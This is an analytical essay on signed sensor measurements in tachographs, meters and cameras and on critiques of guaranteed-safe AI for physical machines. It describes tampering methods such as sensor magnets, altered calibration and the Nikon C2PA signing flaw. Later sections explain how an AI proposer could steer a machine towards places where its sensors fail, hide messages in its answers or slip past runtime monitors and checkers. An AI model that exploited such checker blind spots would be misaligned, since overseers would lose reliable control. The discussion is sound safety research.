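A device that signs its data holds a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check its signatures with a matching public key, which can't be used to make new ones. Signing and checking take five steps:

1. The device computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. It uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature.
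3. The recipient computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the public key.
4. The recipient checks whose public key it is. An authority has signed a statement that links the key to the device, and a higher authority may have signed the first one's key, up to a root key that the recipient already trusts. Cryptographers call each statement a certificate, but these key certificates have nothing to do with proofs of safety.
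5. The recipient checks that the key certificates have not expired and that no authority has revoked them.

If every step succeeds, a holder of that private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that the bytes record a particular rangefinder's measurement, the recipient must also assume that the key never left the rangefinder and that the rangefinder's software signs only its own measurements.

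A signature shows when the device made it only if the signed data include either a timestamp from the device or a random number that the recipient has just sent. The timestamp is only as reliable as the device's clock, but a reply containing the random number can't be older than the request.

Colak, Bishop and colleagues described a weakness in the first digital tachographs (*Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system*, European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2012). The devices signed downloaded records in blocks, most of which had no time stamp of their own, so someone could combine genuine blocks from different downloads into one plausible file. There was no evidence that anyone had done so, probably because roadside inspectors download the records themselves.

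### Pairing a sensor with its recorder

A tachograph's motion sensor usually sits in the gearbox, where it detects the passing teeth of a metal ring magnetically, much like the wheel encoder in the tests with random silences. A cable connects it to the vehicle unit in the cab, which stores the records. Colak and colleagues describe how a workshop paired the two parts in the first generation:

1. The fitter inserts a workshop card into the vehicle unit. The card and the unit each hold half of a secret master key, and the unit puts the halves together. Neither half alone reveals anything about the whole key.
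2. The sensor sends its serial number. The unit encrypts the number with a key derived from the master key and sends it back.
3. The sensor compares this with an encrypted copy stored in its memory at the factory. If they match, it sends the unit its own pairing key, encrypted with the master key.
4. The unit picks a random session key and sends it to the sensor, encrypted with the pairing key. They use this session key until the next pairing, which may be two years away.

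The master key lets the unit recognise any genuine sensor, and the session key ties it to one of them.

On the road, the sensor sends a plain electrical pulse for each small movement, and both the sensor and the unit count the pulses. At intervals the unit sends the sensor a random number, and the sensor returns it with its own pulse count, encrypted with the session key. If the counts match, nobody has added or removed pulses on the cable. This confirms the average speed since the last check, but not the speed at any one moment.

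The sensor and the unit share the session key, so either could have produced a message encrypted with it. This is enough between the two devices, but a court needs to know which one produced a record. Each vehicle unit therefore also has a private key for signing the records that inspectors download. National authorities certify the units' keys, and a European authority certifies the national ones. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson reported in *Does Bob Go to Jail?* (2007) that European criminal courts had received a growing number of digitally signed tachograph records since late 2006.

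### Two matching counts and a false speed

Suppose a lorry's sensor produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre, which is 200 pulses a second at 90 km/h. If a device on the cable blocks one pulse in ten, then after ten seconds the sensor will have counted 2,000 pulses and the vehicle unit 1,800. The next comparison of the two counts will show the difference.

If a magnetic field stops the sensor from detecting the teeth, the sensor sends no pulses and both counts stay the same, but every encrypted reply is still authentic. The unit then signs a record showing the lorry as parked, even if it is travelling at 90 km/h.

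The conversion from pulses to speed is another weak point. If the unit is set to 8,900 pulses per kilometre instead of 8,000, it converts the same 2,000 genuine pulses into 81 km/h. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports that police found false settings in a lorry's tachograph on a Spanish motorway. The lorry's records showed no speeding, but the settings differed from those noted at the tachograph's last official check. The altered settings let the lorry reach 96.7 km/h, although its limit was 90.

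A genuine card can also identify the wrong person. In a British case described in UKNIP's *HGV YouTuber banned for four months after admitting 19 tachograph offences*, a driver used her husband's card to drive beyond her permitted hours.

None of these frauds requires anyone to break a key or forge a signature.

### What Anderson predicted

Digital tachographs replaced devices that drew a trace on a paper chart. In 1998 Anderson examined a prototype of the new system in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, a study funded by the British government. He first described how people were already cheating, using a survey of 1,060 British convictions. In about 70 per cent, nobody had tampered with the equipment. For example, two drivers might swap lorries halfway through a long route so that their charts hid how far each had driven. About a quarter of the drivers' convictions involved interference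 with the tachograph's power or signal. Only six convictions involved radio-controlled devices, which were very hard to find.

Anderson expected most of these frauds to continue under the digital system. He noted that the proposals did not address attacks on the sensor's seal, and asked how anyone could load keys safely when cheats were paying the fitters. He also predicted that criminals would forge smartcards in large numbers, because the prototype stored the same secrets in many cards. An earlier change in technology had already made matters worse, with convictions for tampering with the supply rising tenfold after electrical pulses replaced rotating cables.

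His forecast about cards has less support than his forecast about sensors. The deployed system gave each card and vehicle unit its own key pair, which removed the weakness he had criticised most. In 2012, according to Colak and colleagues, certification bodies were still approving equipment with ageing algorithms, provided nobody had broken them in practice.

Sensor tampering continued. In 2008 a compliance manager at Britain's Freight Transport Association told the trade magazine Commercial Motor that she knew of no pending cases involving digital tachographs. Two years later, the association was calling in the same magazine for tougher action against "magnet cheats". An article in the magazine blamed the European specification for the problem and included one manufacturer's reply that its product met that specification. As with the Mars Polar Lander's software, equipment could meet its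 written requirements and still fail because a requirement was missing.

Nobody knows how common such fraud is now. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) reproduces a European Commission report on 2021 and 2022, when inspectors recorded about 3.03 million offences against the rules on driving and rest times and tachographs. About 360,000 of these, or 12 per cent, involved recording equipment, up from 9 per cent in the previous two years. This figure is not a count of manipulation, and it excludes offences that inspectors missed. The number of officers trained to analyse digital records fell from 20,058 to 17,081 over the same period.

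### A second source of motion

To counter the magnets, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) set two requirements for new tachographs from October 2012. The motion sensor had to be immune to magnetic fields or register a fault when one disturbed it. The vehicle unit also had to compare the sensor's data with at least one independent source of motion data. If the sensor reported zero speed and the other source contradicted it for more than a minute, the unit would record a "vehicle motion conflict".

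The second generation uses a satellite receiver for the comparison. Its rules, in *Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment*, keep the motion sensor as the main source for speed and distance and allow further independent sources. A magnet on the gearbox doesn't affect the receiver, so the receiver is a better check than a second sensor on the same ring. However, someone could also spoof the satellite signals, even with Galileo's message authentication.

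The comparison doesn't work when accurate readings would disagree or when one source is missing. A lorry on a ferry moves while its wheels stand still, so the unit ignores conflicts during a declared crossing. It also can't make the comparison without a satellite position, and it records a missing position as an event only after three hours of driving. Such delays may be acceptable in a record that inspectors read later, but they may be too long for controlling a cart that moves at 20 m/s and travels 1.2 kilometres in a minute.

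New tachograph rules also take years to come into full effect. The 2009 regulation did not require owners to replace working tachographs. First-generation devices may stay in use for domestic transport until they wear out. According to Fleetpoint's *Tachograph rules change*, vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys for hire did not need the latest version until July 2026.

### What a device does when someone tampers with it

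A motion sensor needs a security evaluation under the international Common Criteria scheme before it can go on sale. Workshops then seal it in place, so that removing it should leave visible damage. This still depends on honest fitters, and Anderson describes some who took bribes to attach seals that would loosen without breaking.

The second-generation rules also require the tachograph to record an event when the power fails for more than 200 milliseconds, when data from the motion sensor fail authentication, or when it detects another attempt to breach its security. The tachograph does not stop the lorry, so an officer has to find the event later. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes how inspectors use remote readers at the roadside to choose which lorries to stop. Trans.info reports that in one recent operation, officers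 in Germany found a complex manipulation device, banned the lorry from the road until it complied and collected a deposit of €30,000.

A device can respond more drastically by erasing its private key when someone opens its case. A checker would then stop receiving valid signatures from that sensor, so it would have to refuse commands that depend on the sensor and start the backup. Erasing the key keeps an intruder from copying it, but also lets anyone who can trigger the erasure stop the machine. It doesn't prevent someone from deceiving the sensor with a magnet or a false light pulse, because neither requires opening the case.

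Physical protection of keys also has limits. By 1998, criminals were extracting secrets from pay-television cards with laboratory equipment that cost about 150,000 ecus, the unit that preceded the euro, and one broadcaster was replacing all its cards about once a year. Anderson advised using tamper resistance but expecting it to fail eventually, and planning the recovery in advance. He noted that such attacks were common where many cards shared a secret, but not where each card held only its own, because breaking one card then brought little reward.

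### A protected reading from an electricity meter

An electricity meter measures the current through it, adds up the energy and reports the total. If it signs the total, the supplier can detect a change made to it in transit. The customer can still lower the bill by routing some of the current around the meter. The meter then signs a total that is correct for the current it received but leaves out the current that bypassed it.

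Cryptography on meters may be designed for a different threat. With a prepayment meter, the customer buys a token, such as a number to type in, and the meter supplies electricity until the credit runs out. Anderson says in *Security Engineering* that the main aim in such systems is usually to prevent large-scale token forgery. Preventing forgery doesn't stop customers from bypassing the meter, because they don't need a token to do that.

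A supplier can detect unrecorded energy use by comparing the energy delivered to a whole street with the total recorded by the homes' meters. Suppose the transformer that feeds 100 homes delivers 1,200 kilowatt-hours in a day and the meters record 1,110. If the cables normally lose 2 to 4 per cent, those losses account for 24 to 48 of the missing 90 kilowatt-hours, so at least 42 went somewhere unrecorded. The comparison doesn't show which home took them. It would also miss one customer who diverted 10 kilowatt-hours a day, because normal losses vary by more than that.

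The same approach exposed most tachograph tampering in Anderson's time, when police officers usually caught it from the paperwork rather than the device. The journey from Dundee to Southampton is about 800 kilometres, so a tachograph record showing 600 for that trip must be false, however genuine the device looks.

### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

Content Credentials are signed records of where a picture came from and how it was made. They follow the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Some cameras can add them as they take a picture. If someone later changes the picture, it no longer matches the signature.

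On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released software that added image signing to its Z6III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to misuse it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he used the camera's ability to combine a new exposure with an image already on the memory card. He supplied an unsigned image from another camera and added a black frame, taken with the lens cap on. The Z6III signed the result, and a public verification tool accepted it.

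Horshack got a valid signature without the camera's private key. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, the software never checked whether the first image was authentic. The signature correctly showed that this camera had produced the file, but people would naturally take it to mean that the camera had photographed the scene.

Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that, later that month, Nikon said it would revoke every key certificate it had issued. With a software fix alone, images signed through the flaw would have continued to pass verification. But revoking all the certificates also removed their support for genuine photographs signed with the same keys. On 22 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve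 the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the service was still suspended while Nikon worked on a fix.

Revocation works only if the person or program checking a picture also checks for revocation. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* says that Horshack found other verification sites that still accepted the falsified images.

### A photograph of a screen

Even a camera without this flaw can photograph a screen showing a fabricated street. If the screen fills the frame, the camera accurately records the light it receives and signs the image file. This is a staged scene, like the dummy pedestrian in front of a working lidar.

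Depth measurements can expose the simplest version, just as the cart's rangefinder would expose a photograph of empty track. If the camera signs them together with the image, a viewer can see that every part of the "street" was about half a metre from the lens.

The depth test works less well for a large screen further away. A camera that estimates depth by comparing slightly different viewpoints gets less accurate with distance, because the views become more alike. Flatness alone doesn't prove deception, since some genuine subjects, such as documents and posters, are flat. A staged scene built out of solid objects will pass the test, because its depths are real.

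### Who holds the sensor

The three devices use similar cryptography, but their holders have different reasons to cheat.

| Device | Who holds it | What the holder can gain | Attack that remains if the cryptography holds | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tachograph | Driver and haulage company | Longer hours, higher speeds | Disturb the sensor, change the settings, use another person's card | Satellite positions, inspection records, journey documents |
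| Electricity meter | Customer | A lower bill | Send current round the meter | Measurements for the whole street |
| Camera | Photographer | Acceptance of a false picture | Photograph a screen or a staged scene | Depth measurements, other pictures of the event |

In each case the holder has the device for months or years and can experiment on it in private. The evidence that exposes the fraud comes from something the holder doesn't fully control.

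A machine's owner normally wants it to avoid collisions, but even a certified cart can give people a reason to tamper with its sensors. Each time the checker refuses a command, the owner loses working time, and if many refusals turn out to be unnecessary, someone on the site will want a sensor that always reports a clear track. Lorry drivers accepted a similar risk on one model whose tachograph shared a fuse with the antilock brakes. Many disabled both to stop the tachograph.

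### What a checker gains from signed measurements

A lorry's speed limiter already depends on the motion sensor, because it usually gets its speed reading from the tachograph. In the one prototype that Anderson examined, the sensor sent both plain and encrypted pulses. The tachograph used the encrypted pulses, but the limiter had access only to the plain ones, so the record was better protected than the system controlling the lorry. A checker would have to authenticate the measurement it acts on before passing a command.

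For the cart, the checker could send the rangefinder a random number with each request and accept only a signed reply that contains it. The rangefinder would also have to be paired with the cart, so that the checker can reject an equally valid signature from an identical rangefinder on another cart. If the key is secret and the software is sound, the checker could then establish the premise that the rangefinder paired with this cart has just reported 50 metres. But the proof of safety needs the premise that the actual gap on the track is within 3 metres of 50.

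Signing still removes some ways of making the second premise false. If each sensor signs its data before sending them to a shared processor, an attacker can't falsify all the readings at once with malicious software on that processor and has to compromise the sensors one at a time. The calibration settings need the same protection as the readings, because altered settings could make a cart convert genuine pulses into the wrong speed.

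### The work of looking after the keys

A fleet of 1,000 carts with six sensors each needs 6,000 device keys. If sensors last ten years on average, technicians replace about 12 a week, and each replacement requires someone with the authority to pair a new sensor, who can also pair one that sends false readings. The tachograph system splits its master key so that a vehicle unit can't pair with a sensor without a workshop card, but this doesn't protect against a corrupt workshop.

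The split also created a weakness, because every vehicle unit held one half of the master key and every workshop card held the other. Any one unit and any one card together therefore contained the whole key. Colak and colleagues warned that anyone who obtained it could clone motion sensors and pair them without a workshop card. The designers had not planned for replacing the key, and nobody could have told where it had leaked.

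In 2012 there was also no set procedure for a lost or stolen national or European private key. The European authority kept a list of revoked national certificates, but no such list existed for cards or vehicle units, because they worked offline and checking a list would have slowed the cards down. This mattered because anyone with a key stolen from a single vehicle unit could alter the data on any driver's card, with no time limit.

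Expiry dates limit how long a stolen key remains useful. The Official Journal of the European Union (2016) listed the lack of expiry dates among the weaknesses of the older system and set a normal life of 15 years for new vehicle units, which is a long time for cryptography. Many first-generation devices used key lengths and algorithms that American standards no longer recommended after 2010, four years after the system entered service. Manufacturers therefore need to be able to change the algorithms in sensors already on the road.

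A checker has less time than a roadside inspector to detect that a key is no longer trustworthy. If a cart downloads the list of revoked keys once a day and receives four commands a second, an attacker with a stolen sensor key could influence up to 345,600 commands before the cart rejects the key. More frequent updates shorten this period but make the cart depend on its network connection. The designer also has to decide what happens when a key expires or the list doesn't arrive. If the checker then refuses every command, a clerical mistake can start the backup on every cart in the fleet at once.

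## Whether unprovable perception defeats guaranteed-safe AI for physical action

A signature can prove to the checker that the rangefinder reported 50 metres, but it can't prove that the track is clear. This gap leads to a general argument against certifying physical commands:

1. A proof that a command is safe in the world needs a premise about the machine's present state.
2. That premise comes from sensors.
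3. Any finite record of measurements fits more than one state of the world.
4. So no certificate proves a physical command safe without a premise that nobody has proved.

The conclusion is right apart from a few exceptions, but it does less damage than it seems to.

### Where the argument holds

Some commands, such as switching on the cart's warning lamp, are safe in every state, so proving them safe requires no premise about the current state. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale of world models. Few commands that move a heavy machine are safe in every state. Even braking can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

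Some facts about the state also come from how the system was built rather than from sensors. A cart on rails can't be two metres to the left of them, and a steel buffer stops it from running past the end of the track. An attack on the rangefinder can't change either fact. But rails and buffers don't rule out later changes, such as a pallet falling onto the track.

Measurements fit more than one possible world, but that alone does not defeat guaranteed-safe AI. If the command is safe in every world that fits, the checker can approve it without knowing which one is real. For example, a cart that needs 40 metres to stop is in no danger from an obstacle estimated to be 500 metres away, even if the estimate is off by 100 metres. The argument from unprovable perception works only if the command is dangerous in at least one world that fits. Without any premise about how the sensor's readings relate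 to the track, there is always such a world, because a reading of 500 metres is then compatible with a glass door 10 metres away.

A model of a set of axioms is any imaginable world in which they hold, and a valid proof establishes only what is true in every model. If the axioms are the laws of motion and the fact that the rangefinder reported 50 metres, then in one model the cart crashes into a glass door at 35 metres. No theorem prover, however powerful, can therefore prove from these axioms that the cart stays safe. Adding the axiom that the true gap is within 3 metres of the reading rules out that model. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees a proof of safety for any command that is safe in all the remaining models.

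Tegmark and Omohundro use the same theorem to argue for proofs. They say that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. That inference works for a computer that its axioms describe completely. For the cart, a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a crash, and the real track may have no glass door.

Every safety case for a physical object has an unproved premise. A bridge engineer, for example, assumes that the steel in the bridge is as strong as the samples tested. The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI is therefore about how well anyone can support the premise that the machine's state estimate is accurate, and whether a proof that relies on this premise still counts as a guarantee.

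### What the critics object to

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers a range of objections. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper with Dalrymple, names a 2024 article by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines acting in the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to rule out bugs in the onboard software, but nobody had a proof about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so removing every bug would leave about four-fifths of it. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a machine's behaviour over short periods.

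He also points out that a proof about the world needs data on initial conditions, which are often the hardest and most expensive part of a model to obtain. He cites a Google project that spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. This is a strong argument against proving that a new virus is harmless to people. It is weaker for the cart, whose proof needs only a gap and a speed and can tolerate an error of several metres in the gap. The proof still depends on those data being true.

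In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, says that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. In his view, proving safety relative to a world model does not solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit" and someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

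Moving the problem from the cart's safety to the accuracy of its gap estimate can still be useful. It is hard to test whether the cart is safe, but an engineer checking whether the estimate is within 3 metres of the truth knows what to measure and what counts as a failure. This helps only if someone does the measuring, because the proof assumes the 3-metre bound and provides no evidence for it.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objects that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. He considers uncertainty about familiar conditions a solved problem, but not uncertainty about things the system has never encountered. Software detects a novel object when its internal representation of the scene differs from those of familiar scenes. If a network represents a track with a horse on it in the same way as an empty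 track, no detector that uses this representation can tell them apart. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee a representation that always separates the unknown from the known.

Guaranteed safety may not require perfect perception. A checker that treats every unexplained echo as an obstacle doesn't have to identify a horse as a horse. The sensor must still respond to the horse in some way, though, and the glass door shows that even this can fail. Dietterich's objection also extends to prediction. A checker may have to bound how fast an object will move, and manufacturers keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders behave in unfamiliar ways.

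### Accuracy without exactness

Ammann claims only that guaranteed-safe AI deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed. Her main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Similarly, a proof doesn't need complete initial conditions if it covers every state the system might be in.

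This answers Dickson's demand for complete data and is the reasoning behind state enclosures. But if there is a glass door at 35 metres, an enclosure from 47 to 53 metres is as wrong as a single estimate of 50.

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. She gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers couldn't easily simulate the bat's soft rubber, so they approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how wrong this approximation can be, but a monitor could detect when the ball stops behaving as predicted.

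A monitor works well for errors of that kind because they show up in the ball's actual flight. It is less useful against replay and other attacks designed to match the prediction.

Ammann accepts that proofs may cover only short periods, but argues that this can be enough. In one design, an advanced controller may act as long as the system can show that, for at least the next two time steps, a simpler backup controller could still recover. A short horizon leaves less time for errors in the world model to build up. However, each proof needs a fresh premise about the state. A cart that gets a new certificate every quarter of a second relies on 14,400 such premises an hour, and the decision to hand over to the backup depends on them too.

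Ammann adds, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them explicitly. This is a fair point in its favour over approaches that leave the same assumptions unstated, but an operator deciding whether to let a machine move still has to know whether the assumptions are true.

### A guarantee that needs a monitor

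Replying to Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound approximations that were also informative enough to be useful. He thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

That last point is too strong. A certificate for the cart guarantees safety if the gap estimate is right, and a monitor can sometimes detect when it is wrong, so someone who believes in the guarantee has a good reason to install one. But needing a monitor does confirm that the guarantee is conditional, which the word "guaranteed" tends to obscure.

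Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender agreed that no compelling demonstrations existed yet, but replied that the framework paper was less than a year old and that several groups had received funding for projects that should serve as tests. One of the funders is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body where Dalrymple worked when the framework paper appeared. According to Ammann, part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pays researchers to develop a modelling language that can express both probabilities and plain ignorance.

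Such a language would be useful for stating a sensing premise. An engineer could write that the gap is between 35 and 65 metres without saying which values are more likely. But the language can't supply those numbers. Sensing research from 2025 and 2026, such as the filter for altered runway images and the error bounds for undetected attacks, can supply such numbers, but each result relies on a further premise about the sensor, the machine or the attacker.

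In his comments on the debate, Steve Omohundro agrees that reality is complicated and partly unknown, but says engineers can design systems whose safety is easier to prove. His example is a DNA synthesiser. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro replied that the machine needs only a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved, and a gatekeeper that refuses all others. The gatekeeper compares strings of letters and doesn't have to perceive anything about human bodies.

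Omohundro also asks designers to state what the adversary can do. Proofs about the machine's software are enough if attackers can act only through its digital channels. If they can attack it physically, he says, engineers need a model of the device and a proof against a whole class of attackers, which goes beyond common practice today. A false light pulse is a physical attack, so the cart's rangefinder needs this harder proof.

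### A self-driving car, "modulo assumptions"

David Manheim, another defender, tried to show in 2024 that proofs can work for a physical machine that operates among people. He divided the safety of a self-driving car into parts. Verified software would run on a verified operating-system kernel. A gate would restrict the driving system to actions allowed by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formal driving rules. Ordinary reliability engineering would supply failure rates for the sensors.

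RSS has a rule for pedestrians that shows how the proof works. Suppose the car speeds up for as long as it takes to react and then brakes. It must still stay at least 50 centimetres from the pedestrian. For a car at 10 m/s that reacts in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 5 m/s², the required distance to a stationary pedestrian is

10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 11²/(2 × 5) + 0.5 ≈ 17.9 metres.

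The calculation assumes the pedestrian's position is correct. Manheim's failure rate is meant to cover the cases where that position is wrong. If the rest of the proof is sound and the sensors miss a pedestrian once in a million encounters, the car violates the rule at most that often.

Manheim originally wrote that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only if their sensors were incorrect. Oliver Habryka objected that RSS does not prove this. A road could be more slippery than the car assumes, or an obstruction could force cars to leave the marked road. Software could also misread the layout of a road that the sensors had measured accurately. Manheim replied that he had meant accidents that the car causes. He corrected the text and added conditions about pedestrians and rare events.

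Habryka's example of the misread road matters most for sensing. A rangefinder's failure rate doesn't include mistakes in interpreting its measurements, so the glass door would not count as a failure. The rate has to cover every step from the scene to the state estimate. Manheim mentioned research on failure rates for perception software, but those rates are much harder to establish than a component's.

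Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", listing the assumptions explicitly, and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. Manheim adopted the phrase in his title. The phrase describes the cart's certificate well, and listing the assumptions gives critics and defenders something specific to argue about. For example, adding a second sensor that detects glass reduces what the certificate must assume about the rangefinder, but a faster proof checker does not.

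### A failure rate under attack

Manheim called estimating engineering reliability a solved problem, but he set deliberate attacks aside. Suppose the car's perception misses a pedestrian once in a million ordinary encounters. If someone tampers with one encounter in 10,000 and succeeds nine times out of ten, attacks add 90 missed pedestrians per million encounters, 90 times the ordinary rate. Ordinary test driving would not show how often attacks occur or how often they succeed.

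Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests of AI systems because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A sensor's failure rate also comes from testing, so the objection applies to the state premise of their own certificates. They add that test results can go out of date even without an attacker, as when human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise designers to assume that conditions will change.

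Manheim discusses attacks later in his article, including hidden stop signs. He argues that nobody blames a human driver when someone else has removed a stop sign, and that criminal law can deal with the person who did it. This is reasonable if safe driving means not being at fault, but it is less reassuring to a pedestrian or to anyone who wants guarantees against a hostile AI system. Omohundro pointed out in a comment on the article that punishment deters people because they care about fines and prison, but that a harmful AI agent may be impossible to trace to anyone.

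A certificate that has to withstand attacks therefore needs a premise about what attackers can do. Like the independence of sensors, this premise has to be justified by physics and the machine's design, because tests alone can't establish it.

### A proposer that chooses what the sensors see

The certified-command design assumes that the proposer may be hostile and relies on the checker to stop it. But the proposer can exploit a sensor's weakness without tampering with the sensor, because its commands determine where the machine goes and therefore what the sensors measure.

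Suppose a warehouse cart passes 10,000 places and its perception is wrong at only one, a glass door. If it visits every place equally often, its perception fails on one visit in 10,000. If a proposer sends it only past the glass door, its perception fails on every visit. Each command still has a valid certificate, because the state estimate looks safe.

The proposer doesn't have to be hostile. Suppose 1,000 routes have the same true clearance, and the software's estimates of it have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The estimate for any one route has about a 1 in 740 chance of being more than 3 metres too high. If the proposer always picks the route with the largest estimated clearance, the estimate for the chosen route is more than 3 metres too high about 74 per cent of the time. Similarly, a proposer that learns from journey times can learn to route the cart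 through places where the checker seldom slows it, including places where the sensors miss obstacles.

One critic of Omohundro made a similar point about bridges. Design rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand, and the critic thought that someone who wanted it to fall could follow all the rules and still build one that collapsed.

A probabilistic premise is vulnerable to such a proposer because it describes an average over situations, and the proposer can change which situations occur. A bounded-error premise avoids this problem if it holds in every state the machine can reach. For example, if the gap estimate is never more than 3 metres wrong anywhere in the warehouse, the proposer can't cause a larger error by choosing a different route. Engineers can also restrict the machine to places where they have tested its perception, but the checker then needs a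 trustworthy position estimate to enforce the limit.

Another remedy is to give the proposer less choice. Ammann suggests this for an AI system that hides messages in its answers, and proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. For the cart, people could fix the route and define a single correct speed for every state. The proposer could still start the backup when it chose by withholding a command. With four commands a second, it would have 14,400 opportunities an hour.

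Fixing the commands this tightly also gives up much of the reason for using a capable AI system. Ammann suggests a compromise that limits the proposer's choice without removing it. Nobody has shown how much choice is safe for a machine with imperfect sensors, and the safe amount would depend on how its perception errors are distributed across the places it can go.

### Sensors that guard the checker

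Dickson also asks how anyone can know, even with a flawless proof, that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular device, but acknowledges that people also have to trust that nobody has tampered with the device.

Establishing that a device has not been physically attacked takes more sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that secure hardware could measure temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A formal contract would define which readings count as an attack and when the device should warn other devices or erase its secrets. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack.

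Such a proof would have to assume that the tamper sensors respond correctly, so the argument about perception applies to them too. Adding sensors to watch the tamper sensors would repeat the problem. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this dependence and give it as one reason sensors deserve special attention.

The problem is easier inside a sealed box than on a public road, though. The designers choose everything in the box and know what its normal readings look like, so the device only has to detect that something has changed, not recognise what is attacking it. Breaking a fine wire wrapped round the circuit can cut the power to the memory that holds the key, without any software having to interpret a measurement. This protection still depends on the premise that nobody can get in without breaking the wire, which is unproved but can be tested thoroughly in a laboratory.

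Tamper sensors can't detect a flaw that was present before the box was sealed. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a hidden capacitor in a chip gains charge each time a program uses a certain rare instruction, and eventually opens a backdoor. They propose protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips that are easier to inspect.

### Properties that need less perception

The force of the objection depends on what the certificate is meant to prove.

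| Property | What the checker has to know | How designers can reduce the need for perception |
|---|---|---|
| The motor current stays below 20 amps | One current inside the machine | Fit a power supply that can't deliver more |
| The machine stays on its site | Its position to within a few metres | Use rails or a strong fence |
| The machine injures no one | Where people are, how they will move and what would hurt them | Keep people out, or limit speed and force |

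Measuring a motor current needs hardly any perception. The quantity has a precise meaning, and the sensor can sit next to the checker in a sealed case. To falsify the reading, an attacker would usually need access to the machine or a strong magnetic field nearby. But a guarantee about current gives people less protection, because a cart rolling downhill can hit someone with no current in its motor.

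A geofence usually relies on satellite positioning to keep a machine on its site, but the error bounds for satellite positioning don't cover spoofing. Rails can solve this problem for a cart but not for a drone.

The objection applies in full to the requirement "injure no one", because perception software has to find people whatever they are wearing or carrying, and the world model has to bound what they will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model allow a range of behaviour for each person instead of predicting exactly what they will do. But if that range includes stepping in front of the cart at any moment, the checker may have to refuse every command that moves the cart near people. Similarly, one critic of Manheim's gate expected it either to stop the car from driving well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

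Designers can often replace this property with one that needs less perception. In a fenced area, the rule can be that the cart stops whenever anyone opens the gate. Where people and machines have to share a space, the cart can move so slowly that a collision does little harm. A 200-kilogram cart has 40,000 joules of kinetic energy at 20 m/s but only 4 joules at 0.2 m/s. The certificate then depends mainly on a speed limit and what is known about injuries, and much less on recognising people. However, the cart takes a hundred times as long to get anywhere at the lower speed.

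Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She thinks the approach suits scientifically well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not those that depend on individual people's behavior. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI to argue that they are necessary, though different advocates often make the two arguments. For physical machines, his complaint is largely justified. The properties that are easiest to certify depend least on perception, but a fast vehicle on a public road cannot keep people out of its way or travel at walking pace for the whole journey, so its certificate has to include a premise about where people are. No current method can guarantee that premise against both novelty and attack.
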